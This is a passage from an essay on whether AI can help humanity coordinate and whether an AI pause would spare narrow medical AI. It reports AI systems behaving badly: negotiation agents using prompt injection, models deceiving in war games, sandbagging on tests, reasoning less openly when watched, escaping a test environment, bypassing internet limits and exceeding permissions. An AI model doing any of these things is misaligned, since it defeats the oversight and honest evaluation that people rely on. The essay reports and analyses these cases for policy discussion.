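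AI might also help people check promises without giving away secrets. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who wants to sell an idea but fears that the buyer will steal it after hearing it. The paper proposes letting AI agents discuss the idea inside sealed computer hardware that reveals only the agreed result. An AI arms inspector could similarly read all of a laboratory's records, report only whether the laboratory had broken a treaty, and then erase what it had read.

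Some technologies could make agreement less necessary. Amodei notes that malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it. A vaccine that worked after one dose would be far easier to deliver. Scientists might also release mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease and whose descendants inherit this trait. This would take a few central decisions instead of a campaign to treat millions of people, but neighbouring countries would still have to agree to the release because mosquitoes cross borders.

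### Warnings and the people who ignore them

AI has helped most by supplying missing information, and the systems that do this are narrow. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) describes a model trained on weather and river records. On rivers without gauges, the model predicted extreme floods five days ahead at least as reliably as a leading global system identified them on the day they occurred.

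A warning saves lives only if someone acts on it. In 2020 UN agencies agreed in advance which flood forecast in Bangladesh would trigger cash payments, and sent the money just before the river peaked. *Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (Pople et al., 2021) found that families who received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The forecast came from a conventional river model. The important innovation was the prior agreement, because it meant nobody had to negotiate while the river was rising.

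Machine learning can also help decide who gets aid. During the pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no register of them. Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, used patterns of mobile phone use to estimate who was poor. Their method wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by where they lived. It would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35% more than choosing them from a full register, had one existed. The study did not measure whether the money helped anyone live longer.

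Famine forecasting has also improved. *Predicting food crises using news streams* (Balashankar et al., 2023) searched 11.2 million news articles for warning signs such as conflict or failed harvests. Adding these signs to existing models substantially improved predictions of food crises in districts across 21 countries, up to a year ahead.

There was ample warning of the worst recent famines, however. The IPC (2026), the international system for classifying food crises, had identified famine in the Sudanese cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in September 2025. El Fasher fell to its besiegers the following month. According to FEWS NET (2026), the American famine early-warning network, supplies reached Kadugli and the town of Dilling only after the sieges there broke in early 2026. The network no longer expected either place to meet the technical definition of famine, partly because food had arrived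 and partly because so many people had probably died or fled.

Governments can also choose to stop funding famine monitoring. The Irish Times' *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza* (2025) reports that the United States suspended the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in January 2025 as part of its aid cuts, which made it harder to count the dead. The network later resumed work. No AI developer could have prevented that gap, because the information existed and a government stopped paying for it.

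AI warnings are more useful for natural disasters than for wars, but wars cause more hunger. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) reports that 266 million people faced acute food insecurity in 2025. The Food Security Portal attributes the crises affecting 147.4 million people mainly to conflict, and those affecting 87.5 million mainly to extreme weather. A better drought forecast could help many in the second group, but people trapped by a siege need the besiegers to let food through.

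### AI as a mediator

The best evidence that AI can help people agree comes from the "Habermas Machine", a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in Britain were put in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement most likely to win a vote, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it.

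The researchers also had some participants act as mediators and write their own statements. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and their views tended to move closer together during the process. The researchers tested the system with 5,734 people in all, and got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly that resembled the British population.

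A 56% preference is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not experienced diplomats. The groups also didn't have to give up territory, pay for anything or trust one another to keep a promise. The experiment shows that AI can, with little effort, find wording that people with different opinions accept. This would help most where the main obstacle is the time and effort that discussion takes.

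Later work tries to further reduce the time people must spend. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to stand in for individual people in a similar process. If the models represented people well, thousands could take part in a negotiation without spending days on it. A government might use such models to find out which compromises its citizens would tolerate, though it would still need the citizens' real consent before agreeing to one.

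The Habermas Machine is hard to classify as narrow or general AI. It does one job, but its developers built it from a general-purpose language model, and it needs that model's broad knowledge. Unlike the flood and phone systems, it could not exist without a large language model. However, its language model dates from 2022, so it would remain available if development of more capable AI stopped.

### AI agents that bargain for someone

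Unlike a mediator, who tries to help everyone, a negotiator works for one side. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better overall, though domineering agents were good at winning a larger share for themselves. Some agents strategically hid information, and some used prompt injection, which means inserting text into a message so that the other agent follows it as an instruction.

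These results partly support Krier. AI agents can easily bargain in enormous numbers, and friendliness often helps. But making negotiation easier also makes manipulation easier, and a person with a weak agent could end up with a worse deal than if they had negotiated themselves. Krier's proposal therefore needs rules about what agents may do to one another, and someone to enforce them.

Tests of social dilemmas give another reason for caution. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested language models in a game where players could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone, and could join a group that punished those who gave too little. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often contributed less than some ordinary models. Contributing less is the same choice the two countries make when they sell antibiotics freely. Better reasoning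 did not by itself make these models cooperate, though they are now old and their successors may behave differently.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. The models sometimes announced one intention and acted on another. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. The models were playing leaders who wanted to win, so the games are weak evidence of how the same models would advise a leader who asked for a way out. They do show that a capable model will not steer a crisis towards peace under every set of instructions.

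### Better advice between enemies

Suppose both sides in Fearon's example have excellent AI advisers. If A has a 60% chance of winning and both advisers work from the same facts, the two governments could agree on a settlement. But armies keep secrets, and each side gets a better settlement if the other overestimates how strong it is. A therefore has a reason to give B's adviser false evidence, and could use its own AI to produce it. Whether AI makes war less likely then depends on whether it is better at detecting bluffs than at creating them.

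Advice also can't make a promise binding. Suppose that A is about to acquire better weapons, which will raise its chance of winning to 90% next year. A could then expect 80 from a war, so B could get at most 20 from any settlement. If B fights now, it can expect 30. Both governments may understand the situation perfectly, and A may offer to remain generous, but B has no reason to believe that it will, so good information leads B to attack.

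This is a serious problem for Amodei's entente. If a coalition openly sought a decisive military advantage through AI, its rivals would have a reason to act before it succeeded. He could reply that an authoritarian state might otherwise gain the advantage, which he thinks would be much worse. That could justify the strategy, but the period before the coalition won would be just as dangerous.

AI inspections would help when countries fail to cooperate because they don't trust each other. In the antibiotic example, AI that noticed suspicious sales within weeks would remove most of the reward for cheating. But both countries would also have to trust the inspector, and a government that fears hidden instructions in a rival's software is unlikely to let the rival's AI into its weapons laboratories. The two countries could build and test the inspector together, or each could use its own. Both arrangements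 require some cooperation, so AI inspection is more likely to strengthen an agreement between wary governments than to produce one between enemies at war.

### The AI race and the coordination needed for a pause

Hendrycks and colleagues describe competition to build AI as a race in which companies and countries take risks because they fear that others will overtake them. If so, the race is itself a coordination failure, even though AI is supposed to solve such failures. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, opposes Amodei's strategy on these grounds. He argues that it is against American interests whatever one's politics, because nobody knows how to control AGI and whoever built it first would suffer along with everyone else.

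On Tegmark's view, the race differs from the antibiotic example, in which a country that sells antibiotics freely gains 200 lives whatever its neighbour does. Suppose racing adds a 10% chance that everyone dies, and a government values winning as much as the lives of 5% of its people. That government would not want to race even if its rival had stopped. Two such governments could keep an agreement much more easily, because neither would be tempted to break it.

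The two governments could still end up racing. If each expected the other to continue regardless, it might decide that the danger would come anyway and prefer to be ahead. A government that put the risk at 1% would also want to race, whatever its rival did. Agreement therefore depends on evidence about the danger that both sides believe, and on a way for each to check what the other is doing.

Supporters of faster AI can reply that there is little reason to expect governments that could not share vaccines or stop a siege to agree on a pause. Anyone who thinks existing institutions are too weak to prevent wars has to explain why the same institutions could halt the most valuable technology in the world.

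The reply is a strong objection to anyone who takes a global pause for granted, but it is also a problem for the people who make it, because if cooperation is that hard, a safe launch is less likely too. Governments that can't cooperate before superintelligence exists would still have to decide who controls it, how carefully to test it and whether to follow its advice. Each would have reason to suspect that a rival's machine was serving the rival.

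Some agreements are also much easier to reach than others. Limiting antibiotic use means changing the habits of millions of doctors, farmers and patients. An AI pause would mainly involve a few governments, the companies that train the most capable models and the handful that make advanced chips, though it would still be difficult to enforce. The failure to stop an army from starving its enemies is weak evidence about whether two governments could agree not to build an AI system they both fear.

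Those governments could negotiate without the help of superintelligence. A mediator like the Habermas Machine could already draft terms and predict which ones each delegation would accept, and narrower systems could search satellite images for undeclared data centres. Negotiating a pause would test these tools harder than researchers have so far, because both sides would have a great deal to lose.

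## Whether a pause would spare narrow AI

Satellite images can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are designing a vaccine or training a more capable general-purpose model. A government that wanted to stop the training but allow the vaccine work would need a rule that inspectors could apply. Patients would lose useful tools if the rule covered too much, and dangerous training would continue if it covered too little.

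### Where to draw the line

A government could limit AI systems based on their training computation, the range of tasks they handle, how far they act without human direction, or the abilities they show in tests. The table shows how each limit would apply to a model that designs proteins, a language model that helps a scientist plan experiments, and an agent that carries out a whole research project by itself.

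| Limit | Protein model | Language model as laboratory assistant | Autonomous research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Allowed, unless the limit is very low | Existing models allowed, larger new ones stopped | Allowed if someone builds it from an existing model |
| Generality | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped, unless it works in only one field |
| Autonomy | Allowed | Allowed while a person decides each step | Stopped |
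| Tested capability | Depends on whether the tests cover biology | Depends on the results | Stopped, unless it hides what it can do |

Training computation is the easiest of these to measure, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips. The figures in *What Happens If We Have Another AI Winter?* imply that GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If AlphaFold needed one hundred-thousandth of that, a government limit set at GPT-4's level would still let biologists use 100,000 times as much computation as AlphaFold did.

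Rodriguez compares a fixed limit on training compute to rationing a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Aguirre cites efficiency gains in image recognition of a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a government would have to lower the limit by 60% every year to stop AI from improving. A limit that started at GPT-4's level would drop to 10²⁴ operations in a little over three years. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about that many operations to train, so biological models would soon need an exemption.

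American policy once treated biological AI models more strictly than general ones. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report general models that used more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The order only required reports, but a ban at the same thresholds would have stopped ESM3 and allowed GPT-4.

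A limit on generality would have the opposite effect. It would allow the protein model but take away the laboratory assistant, which doctors and scientists value because one system can read a paper, write code and explain a result. It would also allow a model that only finds security flaws in software, which criminals could use to do enormous damage.

A limit on autonomy would spare the assistant but stop some useful research. In Anthropic's enzyme search, about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. If each had needed a scientist's approval every ten minutes, they would have made about 120,000 requests. Approving the whole plan once would be practical but would not stop an agent that later departed from it. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the limit, because users can turn a chatbot into an agent.

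The remaining option is to let companies continue until a model shows a dangerous ability in tests. Rodriguez likens this to making a construction company prove that a skyscraper is safe before adding more floors. She likes the idea because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. Neither a protein model nor a language model would face a delay if it had no dangerous abilities.

But she doubts that today's tests are good enough. Researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when a high score would have kept them from release. OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. Suppose a test exposes a dangerous model four times in five if the model doesn't recognise the test, and never if it does. If the model recognises half its tests, each test has a 40% chance of exposing it. Five independent tests would catch it 92% of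 the time, but the extra tests add little if the same feature reveals all five as tests. Hackers could also steal a model that has reached the checkpoint, because it already exists.

A government could instead restrict what AI is used for. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, discuss slowing progress towards AI that does all the work of AI research. They count new cures among the benefits a slowdown could sacrifice, and look for policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small. A rule against automated AI research would allow an agent to study tumours but not to design its own successor. The rule would be hard to apply because biologists also build AI models. An agent that trains a better protein model is doing both medical research and AI research, and inspectors would have to decide which matters more.

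No single limit suits all three systems, but a combination does better. A government could limit training computation for new general-purpose models, ban agents from improving such models without close supervision, and test biological models for biological dangers. The protein model and today's laboratory assistant would then remain available, and an agent could still run a cancer project under supervision. But patients would lose any benefit a more capable assistant could have brought.

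### Narrow models that can do harm

Protein models learn which chains of amino acids fold and work, and genome models learn similar patterns in DNA. Scientists can use these models to design a protein that blocks a virus, but someone else could use them to look for a more harmful toxin or virus, because the patterns that make a design work are the same whatever its purpose.

The economics blogger Noah Smith, in his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing "superviruses". He notes that AI can already design viruses not found in nature. Researchers in California did so in 2025 with a genome model, but they started from a well-studied virus and their designs infected only bacteria. To cause a human pandemic, a virus must enter human cells, survive the immune system and spread from person to person. Nobody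 can reliably predict all of this from a DNA sequence, and making a virus also takes skill and equipment. Present models therefore seem much less dangerous than those Smith fears, but halting work on superintelligence would not stop them from improving.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. This offers less protection once a model is public, because others can train it further. Companies that sell access to general-purpose models train them to refuse dangerous biological requests and also use filters to block them. Anthropic also sorts its models into safety levels based on those of biology laboratories, Rodriguez reports, but each company sets its own levels and can change them.

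Governments concentrate on the largest models and on the step from design to physical DNA. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but that rule usually won't cover a specialised protein model. Many companies that make DNA to order screen customers and sequences first. Britain published guidance on this screening in 2024, but it was voluntary, and screening works well only if nearly every supplier does it.

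The danger from biological models could cancel out the benefit of a successful medical tool. Heart-trace alerts might save 70,000 lives a year, by the earlier estimate. If biological models added a 1-in-300 chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, the expected deaths would slightly exceed the lives saved. But hospitals can have the alerts without anyone publishing a genome model. A pause that exempted all narrow AI would allow both, so the exemption should depend on what a model can do as well as how narrow it is.

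### What medical tools take from frontier AI

The programs that read mammograms and heart traces would keep working if every large AI company stopped training models tomorrow. So would existing chatbots, but somebody has to pay to run them. A company that loses money on its chatbot may accept the loss because investors expect its next model to be profitable. If the law forbade the next model, the company might raise its prices or close the service. Governments could prevent this by paying for medical and scientific use, which would cost far less than training new frontier models.

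Medical AI also uses methods developed in other areas of AI research. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017 to translate between languages, and biologists now use versions of it to model proteins. Nobody has measured how much of medical AI's progress comes from methods borrowed this way. If it were a third, a five-year halt to frontier research would set medical tools back about 1.7 years. If each year of progress would have let those tools prevent another 0.1% of all deaths, about 100,000 more people a year would be dying by the end of the halt than without it.

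Chips matter less than they seem to, because most narrow models need few of them. Suppose a company spends $10 million on computation to develop a drug, and a pause makes computation three times as expensive. The extra $20 million is 2% of the roughly $1 billion it would spend on trials. Computation might even get cheaper at first, because AI companies would own chips they could no longer use for training. After a few years, chip makers with fewer customers might develop new chips more slowly.

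A pause could reduce or increase the number of people working on narrow AI. A frontier company that lost its main product might lay off its biologists along with everyone else, and Google DeepMind's work on proteins has depended on a company with much larger ambitions. But engineers who could no longer build larger language models would be free to work for hospitals and drug companies, which usually can't match AI companies' salaries.

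### Whether the boom would restart

The forum writer wolajacy thinks a pause would do more lasting damage than its supporters expect. In this account, AI advances only because chips improve and investors spend more. Better chips bring steady progress over decades, but most of the recent acceleration came from spending, and progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for it. Investors frighten easily, as wolajacy says they did in a recent crisis involving Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress like those of the 1970s and late 1980s.

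Suppose spending on training triples every year and each dollar buys 40% more computation than the year before. The computation developers can use then grows 4.2-fold each year, and a model that needs ten times today's amount is 1.6 years away. If a two-year pause causes spending to stay at today's level afterwards, the same model is 6.8 years away, a delay of 5.2 years. If AI would have prevented every death, people now alive should accept that delay only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a delay of two years.

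The example leaves out improvements in algorithms, which wolajacy does not list among the fundamental forces. If better algorithms cut the required computation by a factor of 2.5 a year, the model would be one year away without a pause, and developers could build it as soon as a two-year pause ended, even if spending had stopped growing. The pause would then delay the model by one year instead of 5.2. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly in an AI winter because fewer people would work on them, so the actual delay may be between one and 5.2 years.

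The AI boom could also end without a pause. According to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), investors are already withdrawing some money and asking for evidence that AI will be profitable. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects the damage from a burst bubble to be "severe but not permanent", with AI still advancing as the speculation fades. This is somewhat reassuring about a pause too, since the chips, published research and trained engineers would still exist. The comparison is imperfect, because companies can keep developing AI after a crash but not under a legal ban.

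Physical limits may also slow growth. *What Happens If We Have Another AI Winter?* cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that by 2030 developers could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Beyond that, electricity and other constraints become severe. If so, spending might not have kept tripling for long even without a pause, and a pause would do less damage than the simple example suggests.

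Katja Grace thinks it unlikely that the world would take a very long time to restart AI development after a pause. The economist Robin Hanson is much less confident. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he writes that societies have blocked large changes before, and that outside forces have sometimes ended the block. But he knows of no case in which a committee with the power to delay a change until it seemed good later allowed it. He says such committees have typically blocked the change indefinitely.

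Hanson's history is a good reason not to leave the end of a pause to one committee's judgement. It is weaker evidence that an AI pause would become permanent, because few blocked technologies had so many large companies and governments eager to use them, and a country that restarted first could gain a great deal. These pressures make an accidental permanent ban less likely, but they also make it harder to keep a pause in force long enough to be useful. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary argument by the blogger Scott Alexander, the supporter of a pause suggests agreeing in advance on "green lines", the methods of control that developers must have before the pause winds down. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, since the pause would end unless governments acted to extend it.

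### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. One is that the pause could become permanent, which would deprive patients of any cure that only superintelligence could find. Some of the others would make AI more dangerous but have little effect on medicine in the meantime.

A pause might come too early. If nothing seemed to improve, people would be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Under Bostrom's assumptions, with a starting risk of 20%, a year of safety work before AGI exists might lower the risk to 18%, whereas a year immediately afterwards would lower it to about 11%. The difference in timing matters only if the public will accept just one pause. Supporters of an early pause argue that people who have stopped once will find it easier to stop again, and that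 nobody can stop a whole industry at exactly the right moment.

Work might also move to less careful developers. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of extinction if the careful company wins and 20% if the other does, so the overall risk is 15%. If a one-year pause lowers the careful company's risk to 9% but cuts its chance of winning to one in five, the overall risk rises to 17.8%. Rodriguez expects pauses by single companies to become more harmful in this way as AI takes over AI research, because a rival could then gain several months' progress during a one-month pause.

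Alexander therefore opposes campaigns that urge companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do, although he supports a global pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks people who are building something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason not to stop, and that employees who resign and raise the alarm can change what others do. In the example above, he would be right if the careful company's pause persuaded the careless one to pause too.

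Even an agreed pause could drive work into secret programmes. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI assessed AI risks for the US government, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that America does not yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. But Alexander's supporter thinks the two countries could monitor each other's data centres less intrusively than they monitor nuclear weapons. China's participation is also uncertain. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* that when Amodei called for pacing, the state-affiliated Global Times described his plan as a Cold War tactic for holding China back.

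A pause would harm patients more directly if governments exempted their armed forces. Bostrom fears that AI work would move from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Weapons laboratories would then get new models while hospitals and universities went without, which is almost the opposite of what supporters of narrow AI want.

A long pause might end in a sudden jump in AI capability. If chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates assumed above, a developer who resumed after two years could, for the same money, train a model as capable as one that would have needed 12 times as much computation before the pause. Society would have no chance to adapt to the models in between. Forbidding research into algorithms as well would cut the jump to a factor of two, but it would also keep better algorithms out of medical tools. In Bostrom's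 most extreme version of this scenario, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers and nobody can govern AI any more.

The fear of a sudden jump after a pause partly conflicts with the fear of an AI winter. If investors abandoned AI, companies would build fewer chips and employ fewer researchers, so less progress would build up during the pause and the jump would be smaller. If investors kept funding AI, the jump could be large, but development would restart easily. A critic of pausing can reasonably worry about both, but should not add their full harms together.

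Bostrom also warns of badly designed regulation that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks. This may be the most likely way for a pause to harm medicine. A small company that makes a tuberculosis scanner could have to complete the same paperwork as a company training a huge language model, with far fewer lawyers to do it. A recession caused by the pause would also hurt patients by reducing what governments and families can spend on treatment. The authority enforcing the pause would need great power over computers, and a laboratory might have to justify every large purchase of chips to it. Hanson finds the powers required for a global pause frightening.

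Bostrom lists these hazards without estimating how likely each one is. He also mentions possible benefits. For example, a campaign that failed to win a pause might still lead governments to pay for more safety research as a compromise.

### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to halt Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's general-purpose models. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, called the decision badly motivated and badly executed but welcomed it as proof that governments can stop an AI model. This approach is poorly suited to protecting medicine, because halting a general-purpose model stops all its uses at once, including any in hospitals and laboratories.

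The companies' own pauses that summer were more selective. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks in August and used the time to strengthen its defences, ynet reports. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The models it had already released stayed available, and it began releasing Astra a few days after the run resumed.

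Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower halt, in which the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, suspended the riskier kinds of trial-and-error training. Neither measure concerned medicine, and Anthropic's biology work seems to have continued, since the company announced its disputed enzyme discovery in September.

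OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, the company paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference with tool use means running a model that can operate other software, as Claude did when it designed its protein binders. A long pause like this would stop AI laboratory assistants as well as dangerous agents if it extended to customers.

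OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This kept a new general-purpose model from doctors and scientists, but no company or news outlet seems to have named a medical product that any of these pauses delayed.

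That is weak evidence that a longer pause would be harmless. Drugs take years to develop, so a few weeks without new models would have little visible effect. Even if each day's pause postponed the end of all disease and ageing by a day, a two-week pause would lead to about 2.4 million deaths and, counting only people now alive, would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. The companies also paused voluntarily and chose what to stop, and they had a strong reason to protect the products that customers pay for. A government pause lasting years would test narrow AI's dependence on investors and new methods much more severely.

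Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since described a different approach. He said in September that pacing does not mean stopping, and that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any training run likely to make its models much more capable, ynet reports. It sets out why OpenAI can safely go ahead and what monitoring is needed. The 14-day wait that Anthropic promised in November applies only to research on later models, so a hospital could use the new model during the wait. Inspectors would still need a way to check what Anthropic's own researchers were doing with it.
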